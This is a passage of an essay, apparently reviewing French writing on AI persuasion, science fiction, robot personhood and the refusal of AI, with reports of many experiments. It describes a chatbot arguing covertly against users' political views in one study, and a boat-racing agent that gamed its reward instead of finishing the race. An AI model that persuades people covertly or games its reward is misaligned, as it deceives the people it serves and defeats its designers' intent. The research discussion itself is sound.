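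Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) studied hidden influence over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

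These results don't support the dossier's picture of almost total manipulation. AI persuaded people most when it argued with them directly, and the experiment closest to the discreet, smooth influence described in the abstract found very little of it. But the chatbots differed in more than whether their persuasion was hidden. The covert one had to wait for the subject to arise, while the open one devoted a whole conversation to it, so a company willing to raise the subject itself might achieve more. Small effects can also matter in politics. If one voter in a hundred switches between two candidates, the margin moves by two points, and Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by less than one point. But a one-point shift on an opinion scale isn't the same as one voter in a hundred switching, and opponents can use the same tools.

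Opinion surveys also miss much of what worries Rouvroy and Berns. The traveller who buys the more expensive ticket to Pisa hasn't changed any belief about airlines. A platform can affect what people do or notice without persuading them of anything. Experiments that change the order of posts test this more directly than surveys do. In one by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), an AI model identified posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and software moved them up or down in 1,256 users' feeds. After ten days, seeing fewer such posts had warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had cooled them by a similar amount.

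### Can the same techniques improve judgement?

Conversation, like the reordered feed, can work in both directions. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. In a 2026 follow-up, however, Costello and colleagues found that a model told to argue for conspiracy theories could raise belief about as much as one told to argue against them could lower it. Participants in the first experiment ended up closer to the truth, but apparently because the researchers had directed the model to argue for it, and they may not have become any better at judging arguments.

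Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) gave people more control over the result. Their system collected each group member's written opinion on a political question, drafted group statements and predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Members preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system profiles people, since it predicts individual preferences from data, but people also state their own views and can object to the draft. This is close to the correction that Berns and Frémineur find missing from algorithmic government. A group can still agree on something false, so agreement is a poor measure of judgement.

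Knowing that a machine is involved gives people little protection against persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy arguments with different labels. Most people who were told that AI was the author believed it, but the arguments persuaded them just as well. The critical culture that the dossier calls for would have to teach people more than how to recognise AI.

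A fairly simple experiment could test Corteel's proposal. Researchers would let some voters question an artificial candidate and give others an ordinary policy leaflet. A week later, both groups would read new speeches by human politicians without AI help and try to identify false claims and evasive answers. The speeches would have to come from several parties so that voters who had merely adopted the machine's politics had no advantage. If the first group did better, a technique for imitating politicians would have improved people's own judgement, which none of these persuasion experiments measured.

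## Imagining machines without domination

Corteel's artificial candidate is a small fiction that somebody could act out in a real election. Kyrou argues for fiction more generally. He thinks Silicon Valley draws on a poor stock of stories about AI, and that richer stories would help people imagine other kinds of machines.

### How science fiction feeds the companies

Kyrou's 2018 article begins with a French government report on AI strategy that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had delivered that March. Villani placed science-fiction stories between the report's chapters and suggested that the alliance of fiction and research might be the essence of AI. Kyrou regrets that Villani never examined how such stories affect the people who build the technology, and looks for examples in California.

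In January 2016 Andy Rubin, the founder of Android, tweeted to celebrate the "birth" of Roy Batty, an android in the film *Blade Runner* whose fictional activation date had arrived. Batty is a Nexus 6, and Google sold phones under the name Nexus. The film is largely about human callousness, and the man who hunts the androids shows less humanity than some of them. Kyrou thinks this theme did not make engineers any less fascinated by the film.

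Elon Musk warned in 2016 that people would one day be like pets to intelligent machines. He proposed a "neural lace", a layer of digital intelligence inside the skull that would let people keep up. Kyrou compares the warning to *The Matrix* and the proposed remedy to superhero comics. Mark Zuckerberg called such apocalyptic talk irresponsible, but he had announced a brain interface three months earlier. Kyrou concludes that the two men's stories complement each other more than they conflict.

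A phone's brand name is weak evidence of what its engineers were trying to build, and the two brain projects had different outcomes. Facebook dropped its headset in 2021. Whatever Musk had been reading or watching, the first result from his company, Neuralink, was a medical aid. Its first patient, who received the implant in January 2024, was a man paralysed below the shoulders who used the device to move a cursor and play chess.

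Kyrou's best example of what fiction can do comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), almost all of humanity has vanished and the few people left disagree about why. One says humanity reached a higher state, another that civilisation collapsed under its own weight. In a 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence. Kyrou prefers the novel because readers have to keep several explanations in mind, which makes them harder to impress with a single future. Kyrou ends the article by calling for "counter-fictions" that would show people a range of possible AIs.

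Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who wrote a book against the singularity, complains that researchers now justify their work with science fiction, whereas novelists once drew on science. Kyrou replies that influence has always run in both directions, and that problems start when people confuse science and science fiction.

### What a relation without domination would require

Kyrou's article doesn't define a relation free of domination, but the political philosopher Philip Pettit's work on freedom provides a usable definition. For Pettit, one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices at will, even without ever doing so. A slave with a kind master still depends on the master's mood. By this standard, a person's relation to a machine is free of domination if neither the machine nor whoever controls it can interfere in that person's choices at will.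 In practice, the person would need to be able to find out what the machine is doing, contest it, and leave without losing anything essential. If the machine had interests of its own, it would need similar protection from its owner.

Kyrou retells two stories from Villani's report that show the difference. In Anne-Caroline Paucot's, a robotic pizza seller has a couple's personal data and advises against a spicy pizza because the woman has haemorrhoids. If she insists, she faces a 30 per cent insurance penalty, and anyone who insults the machine faces an automatic legal complaint. In Olivier Paquet's, the heroine has a self-learning artificial cat that serves as a portable safe for her data. Kyrou takes Paquet's story as encouragement for Europeans to imagine connected machines that suit their environmental aims, and to give up the dream of a superintelligence. The cat passes Pettit's test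 if its owner decides who opens the safe, but would fail if the manufacturer could change whom the cat obeys in an overnight update.

Kyrou's grandest example is the Culture, the far-future civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, which he calls a "utopie libertaire" (an anarchist utopia). Humans live there alongside intelligent drones and the Minds, very capable AIs that run the ships and habitats. Nobody needs money, drones are citizens too, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can leave. Kyrou values the novels as experimental anthropology, a way of trying out a society, and admits that they are less critical of technology than Philip K. Dick's fiction.

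The Culture passes only part of the test. Its Minds could read any human's thoughts, but they consider this disgraceful, and in *Excession* (1996) the other ships shun one that does it. Human privacy rests on a custom among Minds that humans cannot enforce. The freedom to leave is a real protection, but those who stay live rather like well-loved pets, as Musk feared. Banks knew this objection and gave it to Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), who fights the Culture because machines run it.

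Musk had read Banks too. The phrase "neural lace" comes from the Culture novels, SpaceX named its landing ships after Banks's spaceships, and in 2018 Musk claimed to be a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Banks was a socialist, but reading his novels evidently didn't make Musk one. Kyrou answers that science fiction is a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a drug that can poison or cure depending on how people use it. This is fair, but it makes the case for counter-fiction hard to test, since any effect on any reader would fit.

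With existing machines, the more likely source of domination is another person. Kyrou quotes Ganascia's distinction between two kinds of autonomy. A system is autonomous in the engineer's sense if no human intervenes between its sensors and its actions, but in the philosopher's sense only if it sets its own ends. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a human chooses what earns the reward, and the program can't change it. Whoever makes that choice has power over the people the system deals with. That power is less complete than Ganascia's account suggests, because designers can lose control of a machine that has no ends of its own. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

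People can depend on a machine without being under its power. Patients depend on doctors, for example, but a doctor doesn't dominate a patient who can question the treatment or see somebody else. In *Posthumanist Solidarities*, published in no. 84 of Multitudes, Gefen (2021) discussed television series in which humans and artificial beings help each other win back their rights. According to the abstract, the question of attachment replaces that of freedom, and interdependence replaces autonomy.

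### Are robots persons?

Mutual aid, as Gefen describes it, needs a person on each side. The title of Kyrou's 2015 essay, "Robots are people like any others", appears to count robots as persons. Which sense of "person" he meant is unconfirmed, as are the fictions he relied on. In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, including a company. In ethics, the word usually means someone whose interests count for their own sake. People also treat things as persons in daily life, for example when they thank a machine or feel guilty about switching it off.

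Dick, the subject of one of Kyrou's books, used "android" for human beings who behave coldly and without empathy. On this view, being a person depends more on how one behaves than on what one is made of. That would fit Kyrou's later remarks on *Blade Runner*, and it wouldn't commit him to claiming that any existing robot is a person.

Rebuschi (2025) opens *Un statut moral pour les robots ?* by nearly reversing the 2015 title, writing that social robots are not persons like any others. He then adds that it would be hasty to say they are not persons at all. Rebuschi doesn't cite Kyrou, and none of the critics discussed from here on is known to have been answering Kyrou.

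Rebuschi starts from a repeated finding that people act as if robots had an inner life without believing that they do. Most Western philosophers would say the belief is what matters, because moral status depends on what a thing is, such as whether it can feel. Rebuschi instead takes up a relational view, which South African philosophers have developed under the name *ubuntu*, that moral status depends on the quality of our relations with a thing.

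An obvious objection to this is that a social interaction seems to need intentions on both sides, and people who chat with a robot are half pretending. Rebuschi answers with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we attribute intentions to something to make sense of its behaviour. We do this with other people too, so an exchange with a robot may be no less genuine than one with a person. The attributions also have to meet standards, including ethical ones, so nobody can grant moral status arbitrarily.

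This is probably the most defensible meaning for Kyrou's title, but if relationships create moral status, a company could help to manufacture it by designing a companion that people get attached to. A machine that could suffer but that nobody cared about would get little protection. Robin Mackenzie, a law professor who wrote in the same issue as Kyrou, started from what the machine can feel, arguing in *Sexbots* that it is ethically problematic to create sentient beings for jobs we would rather not do, such as care of the elderly or sexual services. If robots ever do feel, it would be hard to excuse calling them persons while selling them for this work.

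In *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, an open letter to the sociologist Franck Cochoy, Bonanni (2025) objects to calling machines intelligent. Cochoy had argued in June 2025 that people who deny AI an intelligence like ours show a prejudice comparable to racism or sexism. Bonanni separates four meanings of intelligence: a store of knowledge, understanding, effective action, and the ability to live well with one's surroundings. Computers have at most the first and third. Bonanni argues that calling this intelligence narrows the word's meaning and diminishes people, because they start to measure themselves as calculators. Bonanni also distinguishes living beings, who are born and are persons with dignity, from machines, which are manufactured things with a price.

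Bonanni's political argument is stronger than this division. He points out that particular companies and states develop AI for their own ends, and asks who would lose if their products had legal standing. When the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", more than 150 experts warned that manufacturers could use the status to escape liability. *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?* reports that some lawyers also object on principle, fearing that robot rights, like a special status for animals, would erode the distinction between persons and things.

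The division between the born and the made is harder to defend. Breeders design dogs and some parents select embryos, but this doesn't turn the dog or the child into a thing. Bonanni also praises animist peoples, some of whom attribute souls to rivers and mountains, because he finds their relation to their surroundings less domineering. Rivers aren't alive, so he apparently accepts that it can be wise to treat something as a person because of how this leads people to behave. Kyrou could say the same about robots. Bonanni's best reply would be that respect for robots, unlike respect for rivers, can bring shareholders a profit.

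### A poor author and an excellent reader

By autumn 2024, chatbots were the machines people were most likely to treat as persons. The Mineure of no. 96 covered them under the phrase "intelligences artistiques", a pun on the French initials for AI. In their conversation in that issue, Baret and Kyrou want people to try generative AI for what it can concretely do and to imagine its future in the freest possible fictions. The abstract calls for criticism that is neither technophile nor technophobic, and notes that these systems talk to us like a friend while apologising for their mistakes. The apologies make a chatbot sound like a subordinate, but they give its user no power over the company that runs it.

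The title of the conversation calls AI a pathetic author of science fiction and an amazing reader. In *La quatrième mémoire*, from the same issue, Chatonsky and Citton (2024) suggest that such a machine can read people's behaviour as well as their books. Books, photographs and recordings already store memory outside the body. They add a fourth kind of memory, which comes from recording what people click, swipe and linger over and processing very large numbers of these traces statistically.

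"Amazing reader" was a generous description of how language models handled novels in 2024. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, published that year, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues asked people who had read recent fiction to write pairs of nearly identical claims about a book, one true and one false. The best model, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly for 56 per cent of the pairs, against about 97 per cent for human readers and 25 per cent for random guessing. Models did particularly badly on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds, the kind of book a science-fiction writer would want them to read. Scores have risen considerably since.

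The description "poor author" has held up less well, at least for short pieces. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories about meeting a demon, four by published fantasy writers and four by ChatGPT. Nearly a thousand readers voted, and they did no better than chance at telling which stories were ChatGPT's. On average, they rated ChatGPT's stories slightly higher.

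Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon ran a more careful comparison in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). Twenty-eight writers with postgraduate training and several AI models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words, and judges compared the results without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked from a prompt with examples, expert judges preferred the human version 83 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62 per cent of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the AI in both conditions.

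More reading changed the experts' minds, so the two halves of Baret and Kyrou's title are less separate than they look. But imitating an acclaimed author for a page is different from inventing a world, and judges who see one passage at a time can't tell whether a machine would write much the same thing again. Weijia Xu and colleagues found in *Echoes in AI* (2025) that plot turns often recurred when a model wrote many continuations of the same story, while human plots rarely reappeared. In February 2023 Sheila Williams, the editor of Asimov's Science Fiction, had already reported several chatbot-written submissions with the same title, "The Last Hope". Repetition is a serious fault in a genre that depends on new ideas, so the verdict is more convincing when applied to AI stories as a group than to any single story.

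AI also does better in blind tests when its work passes as human. In *La machine qui crée*, a review of Jim Gabaret's book on AI art, Morisset (2026) complains that people worry a lot about replacement and pay too little attention to AI's new aesthetic effects. A story that no human would have written might be worth reading even if it lost every blind comparison.

### The refusal of AI

The French technocritical group Pièces et main d'œuvre would regard this testing as part of the problem. Its *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* consists of an introduction by the group and an essay by a reader, a physicist who teaches in a secondary school. In the introduction, the group argues that endless public discussion of AI's drawbacks, benefits and "ethical" or "inclusive" versions makes people accept AI as irreversible. The teacher adds that once the debate is about how to use AI, nobody can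 ask whether to have it.

The teacher challenges the core of Baret and Kyrou's position by dismissing the plea that AI's artistic uses are still to be invented, comparing it to selling a useless product by promising to create the need. The teacher also criticizes moderates, who in the teacher's opinion accept the spread of the technology as fully as its enthusiasts do. Kyrou's own article gives the teacher some support. In it, Kyrou observes that the French government needed an attractive story about AI to make the public want it. A richer story might be even more effective at creating that demand.

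The teacher mainly fears that people will lose the ability to think, just as unused muscles waste away. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) raises a related concern about what automatic reading and writing will do to our minds, since we use language to think for ourselves. It leaves aside the question of whether machines can think.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested part of this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but scored 17 per cent lower than a control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The refusers were right about the danger, but redesigning the chatbot helped, as Kyrou's side would expect. However, pupils given hints did no better in the exam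 than the control group, so someone who wanted to keep AI out of the classroom could cite the same result.

Refusal also has its own imaginary. The teacher pictures people as frightened children with their eyes on a screen that directs them from morning to night, an image that could open a dystopian novel. More than a billion people use AI, and very few of them can have been persuaded by essays in Multitudes, so the journal can hardly have imposed AI as a settled fact, though critics can affect whether people feel entitled to refuse it.

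Some people have refused particular uses of AI without rejecting it as a whole. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their union won a contract that stopped studios from requiring them to use AI or counting its output as a writer's work. Writers can still use AI if the company agrees. Novels played very little part in winning these terms, which come close to Pettit's standard because the writers can contest how studios use AI and can work without it.

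Kyrou's "plurality of possible AIs" leaves out futures with no AI, though science fiction has many. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people destroyed their thinking machines thousands of years ago and made it a religious crime to build another. Specially trained humans now do the calculating, and an emperor and feudal lords rule.
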